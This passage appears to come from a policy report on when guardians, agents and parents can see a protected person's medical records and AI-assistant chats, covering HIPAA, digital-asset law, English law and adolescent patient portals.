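The lack of data was already known in 2004, when GAO's *Guardianships* recommended that the federal health department support efforts to compile national data on abuse with and without a guardian or representative payee. In 2016, GAO reported that the department was about to launch a national system for adult maltreatment data, which officials said could help identify cases involving a guardian.

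That system now exists, but Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) found in *Summary of the Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* that it could not capture data on abuse by guardians. They also interviewed and surveyed experts in state court offices. At least 14 states could readily count their guardianship cases, but none of the experts said they could collect information on how often courts confirmed abuse. The best national estimate of active cases was 1.3 million, based on reports from selected states.

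Teaster and colleagues identify four ways state courts can learn about a guardian's abuse: the guardian's own reports, complaints, adult protective services, and visits by someone from the court. All four are limited in practice. Guardians may not file their reports, and courts may not fully review the ones they receive. Most states have no formal complaint process, and most have no program of court visits.

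Some states have started to check guardianships more carefully. In fiscal year 2025, Texas auditors returned to 22 counties that had performed worst in earlier reviews, according to the Texas Judicial Branch. They checked compliance with guardianship rules, which can reveal missing paperwork or suspicious accounts but does not show how common abuse is.

Powers of attorney may cause more financial harm than guardianship does. In a systematic review of media accounts, Teaster and colleagues found that financial exploitation was more likely to occur through misuse of a power of attorney, and that the person responsible was more likely to be a family member or caregiver who was not a guardian. This is weak evidence, because journalists choose striking cases. Powers of attorney may also be much more common than guardianships, so they could produce more cases of exploitation even if each agent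 were no more likely than a guardian to steal.

An abuser can also obtain legal authority through abuse. According to Disabled World, a New York State study counted using force or deception to get a power of attorney as major financial exploitation. If an assistant's provider asked Ruth's son only for a signed document, it could give him full access even if he had bullied her into signing it.

### Why so few cases come to light

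The same New York study is the best-known attempt to measure how much abuse stays hidden. For Lifespan of Greater Rochester's *Under the Radar* (2011), researchers compared a telephone survey of older residents with the cases known to agencies. According to Disabled World's account of the preliminary results, agencies had documented 3.24 victims per 1,000 older people in 2008, while the survey found about 76 per 1,000:

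76 ÷ 3.24 ≈ 23.5

For every case known to agencies, the survey suggested a total of about 23 or 24. ElderLawAnswers' *Study Finds That Elder Abuse Is More Prevalent Than Previously Thought* reports a ratio of 43.9 to 1 for financial exploitation.

The comparison has a serious limitation for Ruth's case because the two counts cover different populations. *Prevalence of and Risk Factors for Elder Abuse and Neglect* (2015), a journal article from the same survey, describes its 4,156 participants as cognitively intact, while agencies also deal with people who have dementia. *Older people are weak*, a 2024 article on perceptions of aging and abuse, cites a study that found a smaller gap, with authorities hearing about 1 case in 14.

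More recent figures also suggest that many victims tell no one in authority. In a New York City survey with about 8,600 responses, roughly 15% of the older people who answered had suffered abuse or a crime after turning 60, and just over half of those victims had not told the police (Hoodline, 2026). The survey included crimes by strangers, which people may find easier to report than abuse by a son.

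Reports of adult maltreatment rarely come from the victims. In the United States, state and local adult protective services (APS) programs investigate suspected abuse, neglect and exploitation of adults. The Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023* counts about 1.5 million referrals to APS in fiscal year 2023, 57.8% of which were accepted for investigation. Professionals were a source of the report in 57.4% of investigations, relatives in 13.6%, and the person concerned in only 4.7%. Just over half of the investigations involved self-neglect, which has no outside perpetrator. Legis1's summary of an August 2026 Congressional Research Service report gives a newer total of nearly 1.6 million reports a year.

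Victims have several reasons to stay silent. Australian researchers writing in Medical Xpress (2023) surveyed people who work in health care, law, aged care, financial services and law enforcement. These professionals said that older people fear repercussions for themselves and for the abuser, usually an adult child or other close relative. Some fear having to move into residential care. *Older people are weak* adds that dementia and isolation can make it harder to recognize or report abuse, and that people who depend on a carer at home may fear retaliation. Starke and colleagues found that people with intellectual disabilities often lack knowledge about violence, and that the professionals around them may too.

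Many victims try to handle the abuse privately. In the Australian survey, about eight in ten victims took some action to stop the abuse, most often by speaking directly to the person responsible, but only 36% sought help or advice from anyone else.

A confidential channel in the assistant would address only some of these reasons. It could reduce Ruth's fear that her son will find out she asked for help. It would not change her wish to keep him out of trouble, or her fear that she could lose the home they share if she reports him.

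### Alleged monitoring of Britney Spears's phone

The conservatorship of the singer Britney Spears is probably the best-known case in which someone accused a conservator's side of secretly reading a protected person's messages. A Los Angeles court put her under conservatorship in 2008 and gave her father, James Spears, control over much of her life. From 2019 he managed only her money.

In September 2021, a former employee of a security firm her father had hired made the main allegations to The New York Times. He said the firm had copied her iCloud account to another device and used it to monitor her messages, including those with her court-appointed lawyer. He also said the firm had secretly recorded audio in her bedroom.

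Spears's father did not admit to unlawful surveillance. His lawyer said he had acted within the authority the court had given him, and with the knowledge and consent of Spears, her lawyer or the court. In a later court filing, he denied authorizing or knowing of any surveillance of her bedroom. A judge suspended him days after the allegations appeared and ended the conservatorship that November, but did not rule on whether the monitoring had taken place. Father and daughter settled their remaining legal dispute in 2024 without a trial.

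If the allegations about her phone are true, the people watching Spears could read what she told the lawyer who was supposed to represent her against them. They could have done this through a linked account, without holding her phone. If a family had already given a proxy the password to a shared assistant, he could monitor it in much the same way with less effort.

### No figures on misuse of proxy access

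A single famous case can't show how often proxies misuse their access, and surveys have not established it either. *Fixing Proxy Access for Older Adults Complete Q&A*, a question-and-answer sheet from a webinar on patient portals apparently held in 2022, includes a request for data on significant harm when a proxy logs in as the patient. The presenters replied that they had "not seen any published data on this topic", although clinicians had raised concerns about partner violence and elder abuse. They added that a separate proxy login would not remove the danger, because a proxy could still see personal details unless the clinician knew to block them.

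The newer studies described above do not give the missing figure. The 27 acts in the Norwegian questionnaire include restricting whom the person meets and spending their money, but not reading their messages, listening to their calls or using their accounts. A caregiver who had done all three could truthfully have reported no abuse. Court records are unlikely to help either. Teaster and colleagues found that courts generally do not track complaints about guardians in any database, so nobody could count how many people had complained that their guardian read their messages.

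## When does the law limit what a guardian or agent may see?

Lawmakers have limited what proxies can see, but they did so without knowing how many proxies misuse their access. In the United States, federal health-privacy rules govern what Ruth's niece or son can get from her hospital, and state digital-asset laws govern what they can get from the company that provides her assistant. Only the health rules contain an explicit exception for suspected abuse.

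### Medical records

The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) controls how hospitals, doctors and insurers use patients' health information. Its section 164.502(g) requires a hospital to treat an adult's "personal representative" as if the representative were the patient. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines a personal representative as someone with legal authority to make health care decisions for the patient. A representative can read the patient's records, authorize their release to others, and request an accounting of disclosures, which lists certain occasions when the hospital gave the patient's information to someone else.

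HIPAA's personal representative rule limits a guardian's or agent's access to information "relevant to such personal representation" (UNC School of Government, *HIPAA Personal Representative Rule*, 2019). The limit depends on how much authority the representative has. HHS expects a hospital to treat a guardian with broad authority over health care as the patient for all purposes. Someone whose power of attorney covers only life support can see only records relevant to that decision.

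If Ruth's health care power of attorney is broad, her niece can see most of her medical record. This could include a psychiatric admission from 1975 that Ruth never mentioned to her family. The niece could probably argue that almost any part of the record is relevant to some future treatment decision.

Ruth's son is in a different position. HHS explains that a hospital has to treat someone as a living patient's representative only if that person has authority over health care. A general power of attorney counts if it includes health care decisions, but authority over money alone does not. The hospital can still tell him some things, because section 164.510(b) permits it to share information with relatives involved in a patient's care or in paying for it, as long as the information is relevant to their involvement. The billing office could discuss an unpaid bill with him, for example, although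 an itemized bill might reveal that Ruth had seen a psychiatrist.

### When a hospital suspects the representative

Section 164.502(g)(5) lets a hospital refuse to treat someone as the representative, even if state law would require otherwise. It works as follows:

1. The decision belongs to the "covered entity", meaning the hospital, doctor, insurer or other organization that must follow the rule. No court has to approve it.
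2. The covered entity must reasonably believe either that the representative has abused or neglected the patient, or may do so, or that treating this person as the representative could endanger the patient. The rule mentions domestic violence alongside abuse and neglect.
3. The covered entity must also decide, using professional judgment, that treating the person as the representative is not in the patient's best interest.
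4. If it reaches both conclusions, it "may elect" to refuse. It does not have to.

A reasonable belief is much easier to reach than proof, and the hospital doesn't have to wait until harm occurs. The representative may have done nothing wrong. Suppose Ruth's niece is kind but tells Ruth's son everything, and the son is violent. Giving the niece a record of Ruth's complaints about him could endanger Ruth, so the hospital could arguably refuse.

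Ruth cannot insist that the hospital use the exception, though, and a busy doctor who suspects abuse may decide that a refusal would cause too much trouble. The exception also doesn't mention financial exploitation. A hospital could probably count theft as abuse, or argue that it endangers a patient who needs the money for medicine, but the wording makes this uncertain.

Organizations can choose who decides whether to refuse access. HHS gives the example of a physician who believes that access would endanger an incompetent elderly patient, while the University of Texas System lets its privacy officer refuse. A privacy officer may know the rule better, but a doctor or nurse is more likely to have seen how Ruth behaves when her niece enters the room.

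A refusal under (g)(5) also does not remove the representative from their role, because HHS leaves it to state and other law to determine whether a person is fit to act. Ruth's niece might therefore keep her legal authority to consent to an operation while the hospital withheld the records she needed to decide. The hospital would probably have to ask a court to resolve this.

HHS clarified personal representative status in its *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy* (Federal Register, 2024). But a court vacated most of that rule in *Purl v. HHS*, according to Thomson Reuters' *HHS Issues Updated Model Notices of Privacy Practices*, so the older wording probably still governs.

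### Keeping an abuse report from the representative

Section 164.512(c) deals with a different secret, the existence of an abuse report. Under certain conditions, it lets a hospital disclose information about an adult victim to an authority that receives abuse reports. The hospital must normally tell the patient promptly that it has made or will make a report. If the patient has a personal representative, the hospital might otherwise tell that person instead, which would warn the abuser if the representative is responsible for the abuse.

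Under the exception in section 164.512(c)(2)(ii), the hospital need not inform a representative if it reasonably believes that this person "is responsible for the abuse, neglect, or other injury" and decides, in its professional judgment, that informing the representative would not be in the patient's best interests (myctrl.tools, *§ 164.512(c)(2)(ii)*).

Even when the exception applies, a personal representative can request an accounting of disclosures, and the accounting rules do not generally exempt abuse reports. If Ruth's doctor reported her niece without telling the niece, the niece might still find the report in that accounting. To keep it confidential, the hospital would also have to use (g)(5) to stop treating her as Ruth's representative. This conclusion comes from reading the provisions together.

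### Most consumer assistants fall outside HIPAA

HIPAA binds only some of the organizations that hold health information. The National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) lists health plans, health care clearinghouses, providers that conduct standard electronic transactions, and their business associates. Business associates are vendors that handle health information for the others. If Ruth's hospital offered her an assistant through its patient portal, the hospital would have to follow HIPAA's rules on representatives. Those rules normally wouldn't cover an assistant that her family signed up for independently, however much information about her health it held.

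A medical record can lose HIPAA's protection when it moves from a hospital to an app. A rule HHS published on November 19, 2026 makes such transfers easier. The law firm Mayer Brown's *HHS Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (2026) explains that a hospital must send records to a patient's chosen "personal health application" if it can readily produce a copy that way. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, with general compliance due by July 19. HHS stated that these applications are by definition not subject to HIPAA but declined to give examples of technologies that qualify, according to DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes To Right Of Access* (2026).

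It is unclear whether a shared assistant qualifies. The definition quoted in the National Law Review's *HHS Finalizes Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* excludes an application whose information someone manages, shares or controls "primarily for another person". An assistant that helps Ruth remember her appointments would probably qualify even if her niece could see some of its information, but one that her son installed to watch her might not. Hospital staff who receive an electronic request may be unable to tell which kind of assistant it came from.

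The new rule also shortens the deadline for answering a request for records from 30 days to 15, including any time spent checking a representative's authority. Hospitals must still check, but they may not impose unreasonable obstacles. Mayer Brown notes that HHS suggested demanding notarization may be unreasonable. These changes will help a niece who urgently needs a list of medications, but they also give staff less time to notice that something is wrong, although a hospital can take one extension of up to 30 days.

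Once the records reach Ruth's assistant, the hospital's power to refuse a suspected abuser does little to protect her. Her niece can ask the assistant instead, and so can her son, who had no right to demand the records from the hospital.

Other laws do apply to the company behind the assistant. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it requires many health apps outside HIPAA to notify users of data breaches. Some state laws go further, such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which restricts how companies collect and share consumers' health data. But these laws were mainly a response to companies misusing data, and they do little about a relative who knows the password. A proxy who asks the company for Ruth's data has to rely on a different kind of law.

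### Digital assets

The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015) is a model law on what online companies must disclose to people who manage someone else's affairs. Most states have enacted a version of it. The uniform text covers conservators, agents under a power of attorney, trustees, and people who administer a dead person's estate. It gives no rights to relatives or friends outside these roles. It also excludes guardians who have no authority over property, but states can add them, as Washington has.

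Ruth's own instructions take priority. A company may offer what the act calls an online tool, a setting separate from the general terms of service where users choose who may or may not see their data. If Ruth can change that choice at any time, it overrides her instructions in a power of attorney or a will. If she has made no choice there, those instructions apply. If she has left no instructions anywhere, the company's terms of service apply, and the act's default rules fill any gaps.

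This order of priority protects Ruth only if she makes the choice herself. If her son knows her password, he could name himself in the setting, and the company might then follow that choice over a power of attorney in which Ruth had refused him access. An ordinary privacy switch, such as one that turns off saved memories, probably would not count as an online tool because users can't use it to tell the company whether to disclose their data to someone else.

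The default rules treat a catalogue of electronic communications differently from their content. The catalogue lists the people Ruth communicated with, their electronic addresses, and the date and time of each communication. The content is what she and they wrote. According to the Uniform Law Commission, a proxy covered by the act can generally get the catalogue, but not the content unless the user consented to its disclosure.

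Ruth chooses her agent, but a court appoints a conservator, so they get access in different ways. Section 9 of the act requires a company to disclose content to an agent if the power of attorney expressly grants authority over it. An agent with general authority, or specific authority over digital assets, can get the catalogue and other digital assets without that express grant.

Many older powers of attorney probably lack the necessary wording. PATLAC (2014), a commission that advises Maine on probate and trust law, examined an earlier version of the act and found that Maine's power of attorney statute did not anticipate a grant of authority over content. It recommended amending the statute. Ruth's son may therefore hold a valid power of attorney and still have no right to read her messages.

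A conservator usually has no such document from Ruth. Section 14 allows a court to grant a conservator access to digital assets after an opportunity for a hearing. Unless the court or the user has directed otherwise, the company then discloses the catalogue and other digital assets but not the content of communications. A judge can therefore ask why the conservator needs the data, but might not.

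The act lets the company choose whether to give the proxy full access to the account, partial access that is enough for the proxy's tasks, or a copy of the data. The company need not hand over anything Ruth has deleted, because the drafters assumed she would not want a proxy to see it. The rule doesn't settle whether deleting a chat also shows that she wanted the company to withhold a memory saved from it.

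A company can also refuse a request if separating the requested data from the rest would be an unreasonable burden. The drafters' example is a request for "any email pertaining to financial matters". Either side can then go to court, which may order disclosure of everything, nothing, or only material from certain dates, or may examine the material privately. An AI company would find it harder to claim such a burden, because its assistant could probably sort the chats by subject. The company would still have to decide how to treat Ruth's remark that she skipped her tablets because of money, since it concerns both her health and her finances.

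Section 16 of the act gives Ruth some further protection while she still uses the assistant. The company may tell her that someone has asked for her data, and it may refuse the request if it knows that someone has lawfully accessed the account since the request arrived, but it does not have to do either. None of these limits affects a son who already signs in as Ruth, because he does not need to ask the company for anything.

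### Does a chat with an AI count as a communication?

The rule on content protects Ruth's chats only if they are electronic communications. If they are ordinary digital assets, like stored photos or documents, her son could get them much more easily. The table shows what each proxy could probably demand from the company if Ruth had left no instructions.

| Proxy | If chats are protected content | If chats are ordinary digital assets |
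|---|---|---|
| Son, as an agent with general authority | Dates and times, unless the power of attorney expressly covers content | The chats |
| Son, as a conservator with a court order covering digital assets | Dates and times, unless the court orders more | The chats |
| Niece, as an agent for health care only | Probably nothing, unless her document covers digital assets | Probably nothing, unless her document covers digital assets |

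The broad definition of an electronic communication favors Ruth. The act borrows it from federal law, where it includes almost any electronic "transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence". A message that Ruth types and sends to a company's server seems to fit. The act also protects content held by companies that provide "computer-processing services" to the public, a term that fairly describes an AI assistant. It may not matter that no human receives the message, because the act's definition of a "person" includes a business.

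Her son could reply that the official comment describes electronic communications as "between private parties". The definition of a catalogue also assumes another person with an electronic address. A catalogue of Ruth's chats would list the same company every time, which suggests that the drafters did not have such chats in mind. He could argue that talking to an assistant is more like writing in an online diary than sending a letter.

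His better argument may come from federal law. The comment limits protected content to material covered by section 2702 of the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act. When a company provides storage or computer processing, that section protects material only if the company holds it solely to provide those services and is not authorized to access it to provide others. If Ruth's settings allow the company to train its models on her chats, her son could argue that the chats have lost their federal protection and are therefore ordinary digital assets under the state act.

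If he were right, a setting for how the company uses Ruth's data would also determine what her son could see, which few people would expect when setting up a kitchen speaker. Ruth's lawyer could respond that the assistant is also an electronic-communication service, because it lets her send and receive messages, and that the federal limit on other uses does not apply to such services.

What Ruth says to the kitchen speaker may also be less protected than what she types, because the definition of an electronic communication excludes "any wire or oral communication". A court could conclude that her typed complaint about her son is protected content but that a recording of her saying the same thing is not. It might treat a written transcript differently from the recording. It would be hard to justify giving Ruth less privacy because she speaks to the assistant instead of typing, especially if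 dementia has made typing difficult.

Data the assistant derives from conversations is even harder to classify. If the assistant writes and saves a note that Ruth is afraid of her son, she has neither sent nor received that note. But content includes information "concerning the substance or meaning" of a communication, and a court could reasonably apply this to a summary of what she said. Otherwise, her son could get the summary more easily than the conversation.

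Federal law also treats the two sides of a conversation differently. According to the Uniform Law Commission's comment, a company may give a user's agent the messages the user received, but it needs lawful consent to release the messages the user sent. In a chat, this would make the assistant's replies easier to disclose than Ruth's questions, even though the replies often repeat what she asked. The uniform act avoids this problem for agents by requiring express authority over both sent and received messages.

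No well-known court ruling settles how the act classifies AI chats, although a probate judge may have decided the question in an unpublished order. While the question remains open, a company has good reason to treat chats as protected content. If it wrongly refuses to give Ruth's son the chats, a court can order disclosure after some delay, but no court can make him forget chats he has already read.

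### England

English law also separates authority over money from authority over health. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can make separate lasting powers of attorney for property and financial affairs and for health and welfare, and can name different people in each. A health and welfare attorney can act only when the person lacks capacity to make the decision, or when the attorney reasonably believes so. If Ruth lived in England, her niece would have no authority over a medical decision while Ruth could make it herself. A financial attorney can act while the person still has capacity, if the person gives permission.

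English law tries to prevent people from obtaining a power of attorney through pressure. An independent person must certify that the donor understands the document and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to make them sign it. The Court of Protection can also cancel a power of attorney obtained that way. These checks address the danger of Ruth's son bullying her into signing, but the certifier may not detect bullying in a short interview.

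The National Health Service (NHS) has guidance for family doctors on giving relatives online access to a patient's records. If the patient can decide, the relative needs the patient's consent. If the patient cannot decide, the practice can grant access to a health and welfare attorney or a deputy appointed by the court, or to someone else if it thinks this is in the patient's best interests. Practices can limit what the relative sees. They should also consider whether someone is coercing the patient, and they can refuse or withdraw access if they are concerned.

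Under HIPAA, a patient's representative has a right to access her records, but the abuse exception allows the hospital to refuse. Under the NHS approach, staff ask about coercion before anyone gets access, which gives them an earlier opportunity to protect the patient. This approach also accounts for the possibility that Ruth might agree to share her records because she is afraid to say no. But staff still have to notice her fear, and they may miss it if her son comes to every appointment.

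The NHS guidance does not cover a commercial assistant either, so a proxy in England would have to use the general right under data protection law to request a copy of a person's data. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has advised companies that they can reasonably assume an attorney for property and financial affairs has authority to make this request. Data protection law does not distinguish between a catalogue and content as American law does, although a company can sometimes withhold information about other people. Ruth's son might therefore be able to get more of her chats in England than in an American state where her power of attorney did not mention them.

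## What do confidentiality rules for adolescents teach, and do they carry over to adults?

HIPAA and the digital-asset acts were not drafted with an assistant like Ruth's in mind, but medicine has dealt with a similar problem for years. Parents make most medical decisions for a teenager, yet the law keeps some of what the teenager tells a doctor confidential from them. Hospitals have tried to build that rule into patient portals, and researchers have studied how well it works.

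### The person who consents controls the record

All 50 US states have minor-consent laws, which let people under 18 agree to certain kinds of care without a parent's permission (Ip, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians*). The laws vary by state but commonly cover care for birth control, pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections, substance use and mental health. The reasoning is that some teenagers would go without this care if their parents had to know.

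Under HIPAA, the power to consent usually determines who can see the record. A parent normally counts as a child's personal representative because the parent makes the child's health care decisions. If state law lets a 16-year-old consent to treatment for an infection and she does, her parent is not her representative for that treatment. The parent can still see the rest of her record. A parent is also not the representative for care that a court directs, or for anything the parent agrees the child and the doctor may keep confidential.

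Each of these exceptions applies to a particular service. *Minor Records, Major Problems*, a review by the law firm BakerHostetler, gives the example of a parent who agrees to a confidential gynecological exam. If the daughter comes back to ask about birth control, the parent's agreement doesn't cover the second visit, although another exception might. State law can also give parents access to records of care that the minor consented to alone, or forbid a provider from releasing those records.

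A teenager's chart can therefore include both treatment for a broken arm, which her mother may read about, and a pregnancy test, which her mother may not. Before electronic records, some providers printed the two kinds of record on different colors of paper, according to the UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS’s Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records*. Some electronic systems cannot separate them as easily.

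### Separate accounts and age limits

Hospitals usually give the teenager and the parent separate accounts, and the parent's account shows only part of the record. Many change what the parent can see when the child reaches a certain age.

Sisk, Antes and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Principles for Adolescent Web-Based Portal Access Policies*, interviewed 65 administrators who oversaw these policies at 58 US health systems. All but three systems allowed parents some access. At 35 systems, adolescents could first get an account at 12 or 13, while eight gave adolescents no access. Hospitals in the same state sometimes interpreted the same law differently.

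The administrators disagreed about who should see what by default. Some withheld information from both parents and adolescents, which one administrator called the "path of least resistance". Others thought both should see everything except what state law protects. A third approach let the adolescent decide how much the parent could see, but administrators in some states said this might violate parents' legal rights. Most wanted portals that could sort information finely, but their software often couldn't, especially at hospitals with few young patients.

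Ending a parent's access on a child's birthday is easier than separating out the confidential parts of the record, but it hides far more than the law requires. *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals* (Granberg, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) studied families at St. Louis clinics where caregivers lost access by default when a child turned 12. To get it back, they needed signed approval from the child and the child's doctor. Adolescents who wanted an account had to call a help desk during business hours, which conflicted with school.

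Granberg and colleagues interviewed 51 adolescents and their caregivers separately. Thirty-three of the caregivers had used the child's portal, but only 17 of the adolescents had. The clinics' default therefore took access away from caregivers, who were more likely to use it. Nearly everyone thought adolescents' confidentiality mattered, but many caregivers of children with a chronic illness also wanted to keep seeing appointments, test results and medication lists. One teenager with sickle cell disease agreed that parents needed to know what was going on. All but one of the caregivers were women, and all the families received care in one city, so other families may feel differently.

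Some families suggested leaving confidential conversations out of the clinical notes, after the adolescent and the doctor had agreed on what to omit. This hides the information from a parent or proxy, but also from the next doctor. For Ruth's assistant, it would mean not saving a memory of certain conversations. If Ruth told the assistant on Monday that she was afraid of her son, it might have no record of that on Tuesday and suggest calling him.

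### Parents using their children's accounts

Ip and colleagues tested whether adolescents' patient portal accounts were private in practice. At the three US children's hospitals they studied, adolescents could have their own accounts, and parents or other guardians could register for separate ones. The sample was 3,429 accounts of patients aged 13 to 18 that had sent at least one message to the hospital between June 2014 and February 2020.

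A computer program searched all 25,642 messages for signs that a guardian had written them. It flagged a message if it referred to the patient in the third person, contained a phrase such as "my daughter", or was signed with the name of a guardian on file. One flagged message was enough to flag the account.

To test the program, pairs of physicians read the messages from 200 accounts at each hospital without knowing the program's results. The program had flagged 72% to 81% of the accounts in which the physicians found a guardian's messages (its sensitivity) and left 91% to 97% of the others unflagged (its specificity). It missed more accounts than it wrongly flagged, partly because a parent might write "Sue" when the record listed "Susannah".

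Ip and colleagues then corrected their estimates for these errors. The standard formula for such a correction is:

corrected share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At Nationwide Children's Hospital, where the program flagged 57% of accounts, this gives (0.57 + 0.91 − 1) ÷ (0.72 + 0.91 − 1), or about 76%, which matches the published estimate.

| Hospital | Accounts studied | Flagged by the program | Corrected estimate (95% confidence interval) | Guardian had a separate account |
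|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide, Ohio | 949 | 57% | 76% (73–88%) | 7% |
| Rady, California | 1,780 | 53% | 64% (59–69%) | 0.3% |
| Stanford, California | 700 | 52% | 70% (62–74%) | 10% |

Guardians had therefore used well over half of these accounts. Guardian use declined with the adolescent's age but remained common. Before any correction, the program flagged 59% to 64% of the 13-year-olds' accounts and 40% to 50% of the 17-year-olds' accounts.

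Ip and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because their program can't detect a guardian who reads messages without writing any. This holds for the accounts they studied. But about 62% of all adolescent accounts at the three hospitals had never sent a message, and parents may have used those less often, so the study can't show how many adolescent accounts parents used overall.

It also can't show why guardians used them. Ip and colleagues suggest that staff may have given parents the wrong login, that families may not have understood the difference between the accounts, that some adolescents shared their passwords willingly, and that some parents pressured or deceived their children. Since so few guardians had registered for their own account, confusion probably explains much of this use.

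The reason makes little difference to privacy. As with the shared password in Ruth's family, a mother who signs in as her daughter sees whatever the hospital would have hidden from the mother's own account. An account the daughter believes is private can then be more dangerous than an openly shared one, because she may write things in it that she would never write if she knew her mother could read them.

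There is some evidence that adolescents hold back. In the accounts the physicians had read, the odds that an adolescent raised a sensitive topic were about 95% lower at Stanford and 77% lower at Rady if a guardian had also used the account. This was a small exploratory comparison that didn't adjust for other differences, such as age. Guardians used younger adolescents' accounts more, and a 13-year-old probably has less reason than a 17-year-old to ask about birth control.

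Ip and colleagues recommend having trained staff help with sign-up and making sure that the contact details on the account are the adolescent's own. Both measures would be just as useful for Ruth. If her son's email address is on her account, he can probably reset the password whenever he likes. They also suggest running their program regularly to detect guardians' use of the accounts. An assistant could look for phrases such as "my mother" in conversations on Ruth's login, but it would miss a son who only reads her conversations.

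### Automatic release under the Cures Act

While hospitals were still working out how to separate these records, Congress made it harder to withhold any of them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which means interfering with access to electronic health information that someone is entitled to see. The ban took effect for a core set of data in April 2021 and for all electronic health information in October 2022.

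*The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* (Arvisais-Anhalt, Lau and colleagues, 2022) explains that patients and families already had a right to these records under HIPAA. The new rules led hospitals to release them automatically through portals. Before then, some pediatric hospitals that shared clinical notes online withheld all notes from certain clinics, including adolescent medicine, gynecology, psychiatry and child protection. Under the new rules, a hospital needs a recognized exception to withhold a note.

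Two narrow exceptions seem relevant to adolescents. A provider may withhold information to prevent substantial harm, but according to federal guidance, wanting to protect a minor's confidentiality or trust does not meet that standard. A provider may also withhold information if the patient asks, but must not "improperly encourage or induce" the request, so a doctor might hesitate to tell a frightened 15-year-old that she can ask. State minor-consent laws still apply, so they now protect much of what hospitals used to withhold at their own discretion.

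Automatic release also affects what doctors write. Suppose a doctor considers whether a child's bruises were caused by abuse and decides they probably weren't. A careful doctor would record this. But a parent who reads the note may feel accused, and an abusive parent would learn that the doctor had been suspicious. HIPAA lets providers withhold material compiled for legal proceedings, but Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues think a note like this is unlikely to qualify. A doctor might therefore leave it out, and the next doctor wouldn't know that abuse had been considered.

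The ban covers health care providers, developers of certified health software and organizations that exchange health records. Like HIPAA, it would not normally apply to Ruth's assistant. It matters to Ruth mainly because it gives her niece earlier access to her hospital notes.

### The dispute over parents' access

Federal officials have recently sided with parents who object to age limits. On December 3, 2025, the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, sent providers a letter titled *The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children’s Medical Records* (2025). The office warned that a provider may be violating HIPAA if it requires a child's permission before giving a parent access and no other law requires that permission. A provider may withhold the records of a teenager's confidential treatment for an infection if state law allows it, but not the rest of her chart.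 Providers must also change portal settings that wrongly shut parents out by default.

In the same letter, the office confirmed that HIPAA's exception for suspected abuse or danger applies to parents too, but added that using it requires "an individualized, patient-specific professional determination". A hospital therefore cannot restrict all parents on the grounds that some are dangerous. The same exception covers adults, so a hospital probably couldn't use it to restrict every guardian either.

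The UNC School of Government points out that the letter did not change the law. It agrees that cutting off parents' access when a child reaches a certain age may violate HIPAA, but says that giving access only to parents would probably violate it too, because minors would be denied the records of care they had lawfully consented to themselves.

The letter made parental access an enforcement priority, and HHS announced compliance reviews of several large health care providers. It is not clear what those reviews have found. The office has been slow to enforce access rights in general, and its first right-of-access settlement of 2026 came on August 27, according to *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026).

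BakerHostetler lists eight states that have recently passed laws on parents' access to children's health information, including Texas, California and Washington. On December 10, 2025, the Texas attorney general sued Epic Systems, which makes the MyChart portal, alleging that its software removes parents' access by default. Of the 58 health systems that Sisk and colleagues studied, 41 used Epic, so a change to its defaults could affect a large share of American children. The Missouri attorney general's office reviewed BJC HealthCare's policy after a viral post claimed that it cut off parents' access when a child turned 12. BJC replied that it was following federal and state privacy laws (Becker's Hospital Review's *BJC HealthCare clarifies parental MyChart access claims*).

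The most detailed account of a family's objections comes from Minnesota. On May 29, 2026, Shaun and Katherine Johnson sued Fairview Health Services and two state officials in federal court. According to their *Complaint for Damages, and Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2026), their 15-year-old daughter has a chromosomal disorder and needs lifelong heart monitoring. In October 2024, Katherine tried to read a doctor's notes in MyChart and found that Fairview had disabled her access. A nurse told her that staff would first have to meet her daughter without her parents to confirm that the girl freely agreed to share her records. The Johnsons refused.

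The parents could still request copies of their daughter's records. The first set took about three weeks to arrive and was less complete than the portal, and they say they cannot get her heart images this way. Their daughter had no account either, so nobody in the family could use the portal to follow her condition.

The Johnsons argue that HIPAA overrides any Minnesota law or custom that restricts their access, that the restriction violates their constitutional right to direct their children's care, and that Minnesota law entitles them to the records anyway. Before suing, they complained to the Office for Civil Rights. In July 2025 it sent Fairview guidance and closed the case, but invited them to complain again if the problem continued, according to *Hospital Blocks Concerned Parents from Accessing Child’s Electronic Medical Records*, a page from the Center for Individual Rights, which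 represents the family. They did so that September, and the second complaint was still open when they sued. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

Fairview's published policy, which the Johnsons quote, is less strict than they describe. Parents of children aged 12 to 17 can get partial access on request, which excludes information about pregnancy, sexually transmitted disease, physical or sexual abuse, and substance abuse unless the child agrees to full access. The Johnsons' case is weaker than it looks if Fairview would have shown them their daughter's heart records without the private meeting. If Fairview required the meeting even for those records, its practice was stricter than the policy on its website.

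Parents in the Johnsons' position have a strong argument about routine care. They arrange the appointments, watch for symptoms and make the decisions, and a delay of three weeks could matter for a child with a heart condition. Information about her heart falls outside the categories that Fairview says Minnesota law protects.

The clinicians' argument is strongest for those protected categories. In research that Arvisais-Anhalt and colleagues cite, 59% of surveyed girls under 18 said they would stop using some or all sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if their parents were told that they wanted prescribed contraceptives. The girls were predicting their own behavior, and some might have gone to the clinic anyway. But parents seem to expect a similar effect. Ip and colleagues cite a national survey of 1,000 parents in which most wanted access to adolescents'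 records even though they believed access would make adolescents withhold information from doctors.

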